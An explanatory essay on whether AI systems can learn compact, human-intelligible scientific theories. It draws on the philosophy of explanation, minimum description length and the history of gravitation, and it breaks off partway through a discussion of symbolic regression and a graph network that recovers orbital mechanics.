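# Whether AI systems can learn compact, human-intelligible scientific theories

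## What separates a good prediction from a compact theory people can use

Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from their records. They had noticed that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years, so a scribe with a long enough list could work out when the next ones were due. The list did not explain why the interval is 223 months. A physicist who starts from the law of gravitation can work out both the dates and the reason for the interval. The Moon's orbit is tilted about five degrees to the plane of the Earth's, so at most new and full Moons the Sun, Earth and Moon do not quite line up. An eclipse happens only when a new or full Moon occurs near one of the two points where the Moon crosses that plane. The same law also covers the moons of Jupiter, whose motions cannot be predicted from the Babylonian list.

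Much of the AI in science today resembles the list. Neural networks predict protein structures and next week's weather, often very accurately, but the people who use them cannot follow the computation from input to output. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, call such black-box predictors "oracles" and take AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, as the most celebrated example. It is a separate question whether AI systems can also arrive at something like the law, a compact theory that is much shorter than the data it accounts for and that people can think with.

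### How a network learns to predict

A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from examples, each a pair of an input x and the correct output y. The training program feeds in the inputs, compares the network's outputs f(x) with the correct ones and computes an error, often the average squared difference over the n examples:

E = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

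The program then uses calculus to find, for each weight w, the direction in which a small change would lower E, and moves the weight a short way in that direction (w becomes w − η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step). It repeats this many thousands of times. E is called the training objective.

E has no term for length or clarity. Two networks that give the same outputs on the examples get the same E, even if one has learned a simple rule and the other a patchwork of special cases. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, and networks also have an inductive bias, which is a tendency to learn certain kinds of function when several fit the data. Both can favour smoother functions over jagged ones. But a smooth function defined by a million weights still takes a million weights to write down, and training does not reduce it to an equation.

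A low error on the examples does not mean that the network has found the rule behind them. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, trained small networks on a stretch of wavy curve, like one a weight on a spring might trace, and tested whether they could continue it. They reproduced the stretch but went wrong soon after its end. More training hardly helped. Larger networks did somewhat better but still failed, and changing the activation function (the simple curve from which a network builds up its outputs) only changed the shape of the wrong predictions. These were toy networks, and Wolfram grants that one trained on whole families of curves, sines included, would surely continue this one correctly, but someone would have to know which families to include. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, makes the same observation about predictive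 AI in general, where people generally supply the problem, the way of representing inputs and outputs, the data and the measure of success.

### Prediction, explanation and understanding

A prediction is a claim about an observation the predictor has not yet seen. An explanation is an account of why something happened, or why it happens regularly. Understanding is roughly a person's ability to apply an explanation to cases nobody has already worked through.

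*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, an essay in the philosophy of science, points out that people often know how an object will behave without being able to put that knowledge into words. It treats prediction as one measure of understanding, but science also requires that people can communicate what they understand. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle whose predictions are always right and argue that scientists would still want to know how it made them. Some philosophers would consider that desire a matter of psychology. Carl Hempel, who helped found the modern study of explanation, thought understanding was a by-product of science and had no place in the philosophy of science.

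People who think explanation matters disagree about what makes an account explanatory. Michael Friedman in 1974, and Philip Kitcher most fully in 1989, argued that to explain is to unify. Kitcher's version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, is built on argument patterns, which are templates for derivations with blanks to fill in. On this view, scientists explain by deriving many different facts from few patterns, and the stricter the patterns the better. This handles the well-known puzzle that one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, yet the shadow does not explain the height. Kitcher replies that science already has a pattern that derives an object's size from how it came about and what has happened to it since. That pattern also works for objects that cast no shadow, and adding a shadow pattern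 would bring in no new conclusions.

Eric Barnes objected in 1992 that Newtonian mechanics works equally well backwards and forwards. From the positions and velocities of the planets next year, one can derive where they are today, using the same laws and the same sorts of premises, so the backward derivations unify just as much as the forward ones. Yet hardly anyone thinks that next year's positions explain today's. A defender of unification could reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction, but Kitcher could not, because he hoped to recover our ordinary judgements about cause and effect from unification alone.

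Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account (1984) instead explains an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, whereas a change to the outline of a moving shadow disappears unless someone keeps making it. An interaction occurs when two causal processes meet and both are changed afterwards. The account fits the search for a mechanism, the hidden parts and interactions that produce an observed regularity. But Christopher Hitchcock showed in 1995 that it doesn't identify which properties are relevant to the outcome. A cue stick gives a billiard ball both momentum and a smear of chalk, and the ball carries both into its next collision. Only the momentum affects where the balls go afterwards, but Salmon's definitions of marks and processes don't distinguish it from the chalk. The textbook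 derivation does, because its equation includes masses and velocities but not chalk.

The unification and mechanism accounts both look for explanatory power in the structure of the explanation. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) also considers the people who use it. By its criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms without doing an exact calculation. In the eclipse example, anyone who has grasped the tilt of the Moon's orbit can see without arithmetic that eclipses will not come every month and that a solar and a lunar eclipse can fall two weeks apart, while a person with only the list has to look it up. On this view, unification and mechanism are tools, each of which helps some scientists in some periods. Context matters because the same theory can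 be intelligible to one group and not to another. For example, the field equations of general relativity explain the bending of starlight to a trained physicist but to almost nobody else.

An obvious problem with the criterion is that it does not require a theory to be true. According to the review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt's fuller position is that a phenomenon counts as understood when its explanation rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. The reviewer worries that a story made up afterwards to suit the data could meet all three conditions. De Regt does not think that understanding requires truth. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, treats understanding as a skill, the ability to use a theory to generate predictions, and allows that idealised or even fictional models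 can support it. That seems right about how scientists work, but it means that an intelligible theory must still be tested on fresh data. The criterion is useful for judging AI because one can apply it from outside, by watching what people can do with a theory once they have it, and Krenn and colleagues adopted it for that reason.

### Counting compactness in bits

Kitcher left open how to trade the number of patterns against the number of conclusions. Information theory offers a way of counting that he did not use, the principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Suppose that one person has to send a set of data D to another, exactly, in as few bits as possible. She may send a hypothesis H first, and then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the data from it. The description length is the sum

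L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis, including any constants in it. L(D|H) is the number of bits it takes to state the data once the receiver has the hypothesis, which amounts to correcting the hypothesis's errors. If H gives an observation probability p, stating that observation takes log₂(1/p) bits, so an observation with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The best hypothesis minimises the sum of L(H) and L(D|H). A vague hypothesis is short but leaves large errors to correct, and one that memorises all the data leaves no errors but takes as many bits to state as the data itself.

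Network training fits into this picture neatly. Pushing down prediction error is, up to details of the error measure, pushing down L(D|H), and L(H) does not enter. (The penalty on large weights is a crude stand-in for it.)

Adding L(H) to the objective need not produce readable theories, as an invented example shows. Suppose each reading from an instrument takes 20 bits to record. A formula takes 200 bits to state and leaves 5 bits of error per reading. A network with 10,000 weights, at 16 bits each, takes 160,000 bits and leaves 4 bits of error per reading.

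| Account of the data | Bits to state it | Total for 1,000 readings | Total for 1,000,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of readings | none beyond the list | 20,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Formula | 200 | 5,200 | 5,000,200 |
| Network | 160,000 | 164,000 | 4,160,000 |

With a thousand readings, the formula gives by far the shortest description, and the network's is longer than the plain list. With a million, the network's slightly better accuracy saves more length than its weights add, so its description is the shortest of the three. That description is also much shorter than the data, so it is compact in the sense defined above, even though nobody can read it.

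Making a theory shorter can make it harder to read. A compressed file, for example, is short because it lacks the repetition that readers rely on. Other changes can help a reader without affecting length. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues gave people small logic programs that defined family relations, such as grandparent, and then asked them questions about a family tree. Some people saw familiar names in the programs and others saw meaningless ones like "p1", but the number of symbols was the same. Average scores were higher with familiar names on all four relations, though the difference was statistically significant for only one. Shortening the programs with helper definitions gave at most a marginal benefit, and only on the longest program under one set of conditions. The hardest relation was "ancestor", whose definition refers back to itself. Only 32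 of 78 people could say what it meant, although it came last and they may have been tired.

Some rules are easy to read but have consequences that are hard to foresee. One is rule 30, Wolfram's favourite, which acts on a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, which makes eight cases, so eight bits state the whole rule. The pattern that grows from a single black cell is so irregular that no one has found a way to predict its details without running the rule step by step. Rule 30 is an exact theory of that pattern and about as compact as a theory can be, but it fails de Regt and Dieks's criterion completely for those details.

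### Michie's three grades

Readability therefore needs its own test, which must involve people. In 1988, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed one as the highest of three criteria for machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also states its hypotheses in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its hypotheses to a person, who must then do better than someone who has studied only the same data. Muggleton and colleagues observe that most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion.

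The comparison in the top grade is what gives it force. It rules out the case in which people nod at an explanation and could have managed just as well without it. Later work writes it as a difference between two average scores on new problems,

E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h

where τ_ex is the score of people who studied the machine's explanation and τ_h that of people who studied only the examples. An ultra-strong result requires E_ex to be above zero by more than chance would produce.

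In what they describe as the first demonstration of its kind, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether rules learned by a program could help people classify new examples. They gave 43 cognitive science students an invented chemistry, with lists of which substances turn into which through two reactions, and ten test results showing whether a given pair of substances was "exothermic". The hidden rule had the same structure as the grandparent relation, in that a pair was exothermic if any two reaction steps led from one substance to the other. Of the 22 students who had to find the rule themselves, one did. The other 21 averaged 1.76 on a set of questions about new pairs. They then saw four short rules that Metagol, a program for learning logical rules, had produced from the examples, and averaged 5.24 on a matching set of questions. Practice might account for some of that gain, but a separate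 group of 21, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. The effect is large, but the theory is tiny and the students already knew Prolog, the language of the rules.

Explanations from machines can also leave people worse off. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple two-person games with the help of machine-learned theories. They did better than people who learned unaided when the theory fell within what Ai calls a cognitive window, but significantly worse when it fell outside. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) conjectures that theories fall outside this window, and become harmful, when learning them means searching through more candidate hypotheses than working memory can manage.

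Language models can put any rule into plain English, and *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations help people learn. A program learned to find a faulty component in a circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to halving the number of components that might be faulty. Language models turned the learned rules into prose, other language models graded the prose, and the researchers checked the best explanations for errors. People then learned the strategy from these explanations, from an expert's short ones, or from examples alone, and took a test on circuits, water pipes and searching a sorted list. The machine-written explanations gave no advantage over the examples alone. The expert's explanations helped, but only people who had started out stronger. Yet the grading models had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made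 templates that had worked in earlier experiments. Ai and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the models date from early 2025, so newer ones may well write better explanations. The mismatch between the grades and what people learned is the more lasting worry, because it means that a language model's grade cannot replace a trial with people.

### Four questions in one

Asking whether AI systems can learn compact, human-intelligible theories runs together four questions, and a "yes" to one of them leaves the next open.

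A compact theory of the domain may not exist. Some regularities could depend on so many separate facts that every accurate account is long. Wolfram argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can find their outcome much faster than the system itself reaches it, and that science succeeds in pockets of simpler behaviour. His general claim rests on his own unproved principle, but rule 30 is at least a plausible example. A failed search does little to show that no compact theory exists, because mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary set of data, whereas finding one such theory settles the question.

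Accuracy on data like the training data is poor evidence that training has found a compact theory, as the spring curve showed. An out-of-distribution test, on conditions unlike those in training, gives better evidence, and so does looking inside the network. Wolfram also trained a network of about 800,000 weights on 32 million runs of a cellular automaton in the same family as rule 30. The network continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly but got the complicated parts only vaguely right, although a short exact rule had generated every example. He notes that its error was still occasionally dropping suddenly, so longer training might have found more.

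People must be able to write the theory out, and a printout of all the system's weights would not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a gas expands into a larger container. A complete record of every molecule's path would not show that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same pressure, which matters to the explanation. A theory has to identify which differences matter. Kaiser and colleagues add that the system's inner workings can remain opaque as long as it produces a theory whose terms are tied to things people can measure.

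*Can people use it?* Michie's comparison and de Regt and Dieks's criterion apply to this question, and any answer has to specify which people. Students who had taken a Prolog course could use four lines of Prolog, but the same lines might have been a black box to readers who had not.

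## Newtonian gravitation as a compact theory

Astronomers took about fifteen centuries to get from good planetary tables to the law of gravitation. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of physics into three rough stages: predicting patterns, fitting formulas to them, and deriving the formulas from principles. The paper counts a discovery as progress if it compresses more phenomena into a simpler mathematical structure. Astronomy is a good test of that idea because enough of the old predictions survive for historians to measure their errors.

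### From Ptolemy to Kepler

In the second century, Ptolemy set out to predict where each planet would appear against the stars, assuming that the Earth stands still and that all heavenly motion is built from circles. A planet moves round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one. The Earth sits slightly to one side of the large circle's centre, and the epicycle's centre advances at a steady rate as seen from a point on the other side, the equant. The epicycle produces the backward loops that planets make in the sky, and the off-centre positions of the Earth and the equant produce the planets' changes of speed. Astronomers were still using this scheme around 1500, with nearly all of Ptolemy's own numbers. *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (Gingerich, 1975) compared their published predictions with modern calculations and found errors of up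 to 5 degrees for Mars, ten times the width of the full Moon.

In 1543 Copernicus put the Sun near the centre and set the Earth moving, but he kept the circles. For longitude (position along the zodiac), Gingerich counts 18 circles in Copernicus's system and 15 in Ptolemy's, and he calls the popular story that Copernicus replaced some eighty circles with thirty-four a myth. Errors for Mars reached about 5 degrees in both systems. Copernicus's advantage was that his system fixed the relative sizes of the orbits. It attributes the planets' backward loops to the Earth's own motion, so the size of a planet's loop determines its distance from the Sun as a multiple of the Earth's. In Ptolemy's system the relative sizes were arbitrary, because an astronomer could scale up all of one planet's circles without changing where the planet appeared. The distances did little for prediction at the time,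 but Kepler could not have found his third law without them.

Historians disagree about whether Copernicus also predicted better. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent nearly four decades comparing both systems with his observations, and Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* tabulates the comparisons in his notebooks. Copernicus came closer in 172 of 301 comparisons of longitude, including 116 of the 148 for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Ptolemy came closer for the Sun, and in 118 of 198 comparisons of latitude. The essay concludes that Copernicus was superior on balance. But the comparisons come in clusters (31 of the 59 longitudes for Mars date from two years), so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be. A system can also be closer more often and still have worst errors that are just as large. On 20 August 1593, the Ptolemaic prediction for Mars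 was about 5 degrees ahead of its observed position and the Copernican one about 4½ degrees behind. Accuracy gave astronomers some reason to lean towards Copernicus, but hardly a decisive one.

Tycho observed the planets all the way round their orbits, where earlier astronomers had checked a few key points, and his best positions were good to a minute or two of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). Johannes Kepler used them to work on Mars. He first tried a circle with an equant, which matched Tycho's key longitudes to about 2 minutes but put Mars at the wrong distances from the Sun. When he shifted the circle to correct the distances, the errors in longitude rose to 8 minutes. Kepler trusted Tycho's observations too much to ignore 8 minutes, so he gave up the circle. He published two laws in 1609 and a third in 1619:

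1. Each planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus.
2. The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
3. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, the calculated planetary positions were now off by at most about a quarter of the Moon's width, roughly a fortieth of the worst errors for Mars before Kepler. This accuracy did not establish Kepler's laws, however. By 1680 Newton knew of seven ways of calculating the orbits, all about equally accurate, and most of them replaced the equal-areas rule with some other construction. Even the ellipse could have been a convenient approximation, since the short axis of Mars's orbit is only 0.4 per cent shorter than the long one.

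Modern writers usually class Kepler's laws as phenomenological, meaning that they relate observed quantities without explaining what causes the relation. Kepler would have objected because, as Shalyt and colleagues point out, he was looking for causes and called his work "celestial physics". Later physicists kept his formulas but dropped the causes he proposed.

### One law in place of three

Newton's law is that any two bodies attract each other with a force

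F = GMm/r²

where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the body of mass m accelerates at GM/r², whatever its own mass.

Kepler's third law follows quickly if the orbit is a circle and the central body is heavy enough to stay nearly still. A planet that goes round a circle of radius r in time T has speed v = 2πr/T. To stay on the circle it must accelerate towards the centre at v²/r, which comes to 4π²r/T². Gravity has to supply that acceleration, so

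4π²r/T² = GM/r²

and therefore

T² = (4π²/GM) r³

The quantity in brackets contains only the Sun's mass and constants, so it is the same for every planet.

Historically, the argument ran from Kepler's laws to the law of force. Christiaan Huygens published the mathematics of circular motion in 1673, and anyone who combined it with Kepler's third law could infer that the Sun's pull weakens roughly as the square of the distance. Robert Hooke, and later Edmond Halley, asked Newton what path a body would follow under such a pull if its distance could vary. In November 1684 Newton sent Halley a proof that the path is an ellipse, or a parabola or hyperbola if the body moves fast enough. He also proved that any force directed at a fixed centre makes a body sweep out equal areas in equal times, however the force varies with distance. Kepler's second law is therefore evidence about the direction of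 the force, and his third is evidence about how the force weakens with distance.

The test that tied the heavens to the ground used the Moon. Near the Earth's surface a dropped object accelerates at g, about 9.81 m/s². The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre. If the pull that makes apples fall weakens as the inverse square, then at the Moon it should be

9.81/60² = 9.81/3,600 ≈ 0.00273 m/s²

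The Moon's actual acceleration comes from its orbit. With r = 60 × 6,370 km, or 3.82 × 10⁸ m, and T = 27.3 days, or 2.36 × 10⁶ s,

4π²r/T² ≈ 0.00271 m/s²

The two values agree to within 1 per cent. In Newton's version of the comparison, the Moon falls towards the Earth in one minute as far as a stone near the ground falls in one second, about 4.9 metres. One number comes from experiments on the ground and the other from the Moon's distance and period, with no adjustable parameter to make them match.

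Newton had to assume his laws of motion, a space that obeys Euclid's geometry and a single time that holds everywhere. He also assumed that every particle of matter attracts every other, which let him prove that a uniform sphere pulls as if all its mass were at its centre.

### Counting the bits

Comparing description lengths shows whether Kepler's third law compresses the data on the six planets he knew. The following illustrative encoding uses modern values and round code lengths.

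Suppose a sender and receiver both know the planets' mean distances, and the sender has to transmit their periods to the nearest 0.1 per cent. The range from 1 day to 100,000 days contains about 11,500 steps of that size, so each period takes 14 bits and a plain table of six periods takes 84 bits.

With the rule, the sender transmits the formula T = k × rᵖ once, which takes 30 bits: 10 to pick the form from a shared list of about a thousand simple formulas, 6 for the exponent p = 3/2 (two small whole numbers at 3 bits each), and 14 for the constant k, the same as for a period. Each period calculated from the rule is within one step of the true one, so the sender can correct it with −1, 0 or +1, which takes 2 bits. The six corrections add 12 bits, for a total of 42, half the length of the table.

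Jupiter's four large moons follow the same rule with a different constant. The sender has already sent the formula and the exponent, so adding the moons takes 14 bits for their constant and 8 for corrections.

| Periods to transmit | Plain table | Rule plus corrections | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six planets | 84 bits | 42 bits | 42 bits |
| Six planets and four moons of Jupiter | 140 bits | 64 bits | 76 bits |

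Every further moon of Jupiter would add 14 bits to the table but only 2 to the description that uses the rule.

Newton's law would do worse than Kepler's on the six periods alone, because the sender would also have to transmit the laws of motion, which add nothing there to what Kepler's formula provides. It does better over a wider range of facts. The constant for Jupiter's moons, which is just another number in Kepler's version, gives Jupiter's mass in Newton's, about 1/1,047 of the Sun's. An astronomer can reuse that mass to calculate how Jupiter disturbs Saturn. The same law covers falling stones, tides and comets. For the comet of 1723, Newton's method gave positions within 1 minute of arc of the observed ones, although comets cross the planets' plane at steep angles and some go round the Sun in the opposite direction.

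### A short formula that failed

Being short is not enough, as the Titius–Bode rule showed. In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius noticed a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, and Johann Bode made it famous. In astronomical units (the Earth's distance is 1), the rule is

r = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵐ

with m = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Mercury gets 0.4 alone, and the place for m = 3 was empty. The rule fitted all six known planets to within about 5 per cent. It then did something that usually counts strongly in a theory's favour, which was to predict new observations. Uranus, discovered in 1781, lies at about 19.2 units, where the rule gives 19.6. Bode urged astronomers to search the gap at 2.8, and in 1801 they found Ceres, now classed as a dwarf planet, at 2.77.

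The Titius-Bode rule's successful predictions ended with the discovery of Neptune in 1846. The rule puts the next planet after Uranus at 38.8 astronomical units from the Sun, but Neptune is at about 30.1. Given Neptune's actual distance, Kepler's third law yields a period of 164.9 years, and the true period is 164.8.

Counting bits would have revealed the weakness of the Titius–Bode formula earlier. On the same 0.1 per cent scale, the five distances other than the Earth's take 13 bits each, or 65 in all. The formula takes about 24 bits to state, including its constants and the position of the gap, and because its errors run to 5 per cent, correcting each distance takes another 7. The total is 59 bits, and a slightly different encoding could eliminate the saving of 6. The formula's success with Uranus was also less impressive than it sounds. The predicted distances roughly double each time,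 so a planet placed at random beyond Saturn, on a scale where each doubling is equally likely, would land within 2 per cent of one of them about one time in seventeen. Ceres makes coincidence harder to believe, and some simulations produce planetary systems with regular spacing, but nobody has derived the rule from anything else.

Mary Blagg's 1913 revision of the Titius–Bode law fits Neptune well and works for several systems of moons. However, it relies on a correction curve drawn from the observed distances and needs new constants for each system, so the formula itself contains much of the data.

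Newton himself failed in this way when he tried to treat the resistance of fluids as he had treated gravity. He wrote the force as a sum of terms in powers of velocity and tried to find the powers by experiment, but no such sum fitted his pendulum data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the contributions he wanted to separate do not exist separately, and that he achieved only a curve fit.

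### Errors that led somewhere

Kepler's laws are false if Newton's law is true, because the planets pull on one another. Newton saw this by the end of 1684 and wrote that calculating all the motions together would "exceed the force of human wit". So the law is easy to state and to reason with, but many of its exact consequences are hard to compute. The law implies that Kepler's laws would hold exactly if the Sun were at rest and the planets did not affect each other. Any departure from an ellipse must therefore have a cause that astronomers can look for.

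The Moon provided an early scare. Newton had proved that a nearly circular orbit keeps its long axis pointing the same way only if the force is exactly inverse-square. If θ is the angle a body travels between its farthest and nearest points, the force varies as r to the power

n = (180/θ)² − 3

With θ = 180 degrees, this gives n = −2. The Moon's orbit turns by about 3 degrees per revolution, so θ is 181.5 degrees and n is about −2.016. Newton attributed the difference to the Sun's pull, but his own calculation accounted for only about half of it. In the 1740s the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law. He then carried the calculation further and found that the original law accounted for all of the turning.

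By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path, and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris used Newton's theory to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. Johann Galle found Neptune from Berlin on the night of 23 September 1846, within a degree of the predicted place. Le Verrier could not have made this prediction from a table of Uranus's past positions alone. He and John Couch Adams, who had made a similar calculation in England, both started from the distance given by the Titius–Bode rule, which was much too large. They still got the direction about right, because a heavier planet farther away would have disturbed Uranus in much the same way over the relevant years.

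Le Verrier tried the same reasoning on Mercury, whose orbit also turns slowly. The pull of the other planets explains most of the turning but leaves about 43 seconds of arc per century unexplained, or one degree in over 8,000 years. He proposed another hidden planet, closer to the Sun, and astronomers searched for decades without finding one. In 1894 Asaph Hall noted that an exponent of 2.00000016 in place of 2 would remove the discrepancy. But it is hard to change a law that covers many things to fit just one of them. The new exponent also changed the Moon's predicted orbit, and Ernest Brown's later work on the Moon ruled it out. Einstein accounted for the 43 seconds in 1915 with general relativity, which replaced Newton's assumptions about space and time and gives Newton's law as an approximation when gravity is weak and motion is slow.

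### A law without a cause

When the *Principia* appeared in 1687, the chief complaint on the Continent was that it gave no cause of gravity. Many natural philosophers there followed Descartes, who had held that a whirling fluid carries the planets around, and they expected one body to move another only by contact. Huygens accepted that an inverse-square pull reaches the Moon and holds the planets in their orbits, but not that every small part of every body attracts every other, because he could see no mechanical explanation for it. A reviewer in the *Journal des Sçavants* called the book's mechanics the most perfect imaginable and asked Newton to supply a physics to match. In 1689 Leibniz published a fluid theory that led to the same inverse-square relation, so nobody could tell from the relation alone which theory was right.

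Newton answered in the second edition, in 1713, that he had not been able to deduce the reason for gravity's properties from the phenomena, and added, "I do not feign hypotheses". He thought it enough that gravity exists and acts according to the laws he had given. He also had evidence against the fluid, since comets pass through the planets' region in all directions without any sign of resistance.

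The reply is fair for prediction, since Le Verrier needed no mechanism to find Neptune. But Huygens's objection also raised a physical problem. If an unseen medium pushes Jupiter towards the Sun, the medium could recoil instead of the Sun, and Newton would have no grounds to assume that Jupiter pulls back on the Sun equally hard. He could not settle that by declining to guess at causes. Astronomers ended the opposition in the later eighteenth century by using mutual attraction to calculate how the planets depart from their ellipses.

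Newton's law explains Kepler's three laws but not the attraction itself, just as Kepler's laws had left the orbits unexplained. By the 1790s most researchers in the field had learned to reason from attraction as a starting point, and the lack of an explanation no longer troubled them. They routinely used a law that Huygens had found unintelligible, which fits de Regt and Dieks's view that intelligibility depends on the user.

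## Searching for equations in planetary data

Kepler spent years trying one curve after another to fit the orbit of Mars. Symbolic regression automates that kind of trial and error. The user supplies a table of measurements and a list of what the formula may contain, such as the variables and the operations + and ×, and the program searches for a formula that fits the table, penalizing complexity. Unlike ordinary curve fitting, which only adjusts the numbers in a formula someone has already chosen, symbolic regression also has to find the formula's form.

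Finding the right equation is hard because there are so many candidates. Ten symbols can make ten billion strings of length ten, and any constant in a formula can take infinitely many values. No known method is sure to find the best formula quickly, so many programs start with a collection of poor formulas and improve it by a process like natural selection.

### How the search works

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a free program that stores each formula as a tree. In the tree for T = 2 × r, the multiplication sign is at the top, with one branch to the 2 and one to the r. PySR measures a formula's complexity by counting the nodes in its tree, unless the user chooses another measure. Each operation, variable or constant is one node, so this formula has a complexity of three.

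Kepler's third law makes a small example. The data are the mean distances r of the six planets he knew, in astronomical units, and their periods T in years. The permitted operations are +, −, × and √. Roughly as PySR does it, the search runs as follows:

1. The program makes up a population of short random formulas.
2. It draws a few of them at random, compares their errors on the data and usually picks the most accurate.
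3. It copies that formula and changes the copy. A mutation alters one part of the tree and can turn 2 + r into 2 × r. A crossover swaps branches between two trees. If 2 × r and 1 + √r exchange the branches "2" and "√r", the results are √r × r and 1 + 2.
4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population.
5. Every so often, the program simplifies the formulas by algebra and adjusts their constants to reduce the error, using calculus much as network training does. For T = c × r, the best c is 2.84.
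6. The program returns to step 2, keeping a record of the most accurate formula so far at each number of nodes.

PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because a useless formula can be one mutation away from a useful one. For example, x × x − x × x simplifies to zero, but if a mutation changes one x to y before simplification, the formula becomes x × x − x × y. PySR also runs many populations side by side and lets formulas migrate between them, so that a formula that does well early does not take over every population.

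These are some of the formulas that such a search would come across, with their errors worked out from modern values (the error is the square root of the average squared difference):

| Formula | Nodes | Error in the period, in years |
|---|---|---|
| T = r | 1 | 8.6 |
| T = 2.84 × r | 3 | 2.1 |
| T = r × √r | 4 | 0.003 |
| T = 3.18 × r − 2.23 | 5 | 1.3 |
| T = r × √r + c, with the best c | 6 | 0.003 |

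Plotting the lowest error found against the number of nodes gives a trade-off curve, also called the Pareto front. A formula is on the curve if no other formula of the same size or smaller is more accurate. T = 3.18 × r − 2.23 is not on the curve, because r × √r is shorter and more accurate. To choose one formula from the curve, PySR divides each formula's gain in accuracy over the previous one by the number of nodes added. Going from three nodes to four cuts the error several hundredfold, and adding two more barely reduces it further, so PySR picks T = r × √r. Squaring both sides gives T² = r³, which is Kepler's third law in these units.

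The trade-off resembles description length, with the node count in place of L(H) and the error in place of L(D|H). But a node count doesn't measure how familiar a formula is to its reader. Cranmer lets users set their own complexity measure because a function that particle physicists use every day can look very strange to someone who studies fluids. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, a 2022 review, calls a model interpretable if one can trace the relation between its input and output succinctly. This condition is weaker than de Regt and Dieks's, since a person can trace a formula of forty nodes step by step and still be unable to foresee what it implies.

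### From BACON to PySR

Pat Langley's BACON program, introduced in 1977, recovered simple physical laws from idealised data by using rules of thumb, such as trying the ratio of two quantities that rise together. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson applied an evolutionary search to recordings of moving objects, including pendulums. Their software, Eureqa, made the method practical for noisy measurements.

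AI Feynman first trains a neural network on the data, then uses it to detect symmetries or parts of the problem that it can solve separately. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) reports that the method recovered all 100 test equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while earlier public software recovered 71. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that looks for the best formula at each level of complexity and tolerates far more noise. Miles Cranmer released PySR, an open-source program for working scientists, in the same year.

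### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used PySR to look for the law of gravitation in the motions of the solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kg) from NASA's HORIZONS service, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to the start of 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and kept the last three for validation. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates the positions from equations of motion, including gravity, that it has fitted to observations, although the team calls the calculated data observations too. The law the team was looking for had therefore already been used to produce the data.

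The team first trained a neural network and then fitted a formula to one part of it, because an evolutionary search on the orbits directly would have been far too slow, especially with the masses unknown. They used a graph network, which treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link, so 31 bodies have 465 links. For each link, the same small neural network takes in the displacement between the two bodies and one number for each body, and outputs a vector that researchers call a message.

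The design makes the messages act as forces. The message from body j to body i is exactly opposite to the one from i to j. The model adds up the messages eᵢⱼ that reach body i and divides by that body's number vᵢ to get its acceleration:

aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

This is Newton's second law with vᵢ in place of the mass. Training adjusts the vᵢ along with the network's weights until the predicted accelerations are close to the recorded ones. The team fixed only the Sun's value, at 1, because otherwise the model could double every mass and every force without changing any acceleration.

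The trained network predicted accelerations with a typical error of 4 or 5 per cent, and the orbits calculated from them drifted from the true ones after several months. The masses were wrong by 9.1 per cent on average, and the errors were largest for bodies that hardly disturb anything else. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration under gravity, so the only evidence of its mass is its pull on its neighbours. Mercury and Venus have no moons to pull on, and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid pull very weakly.

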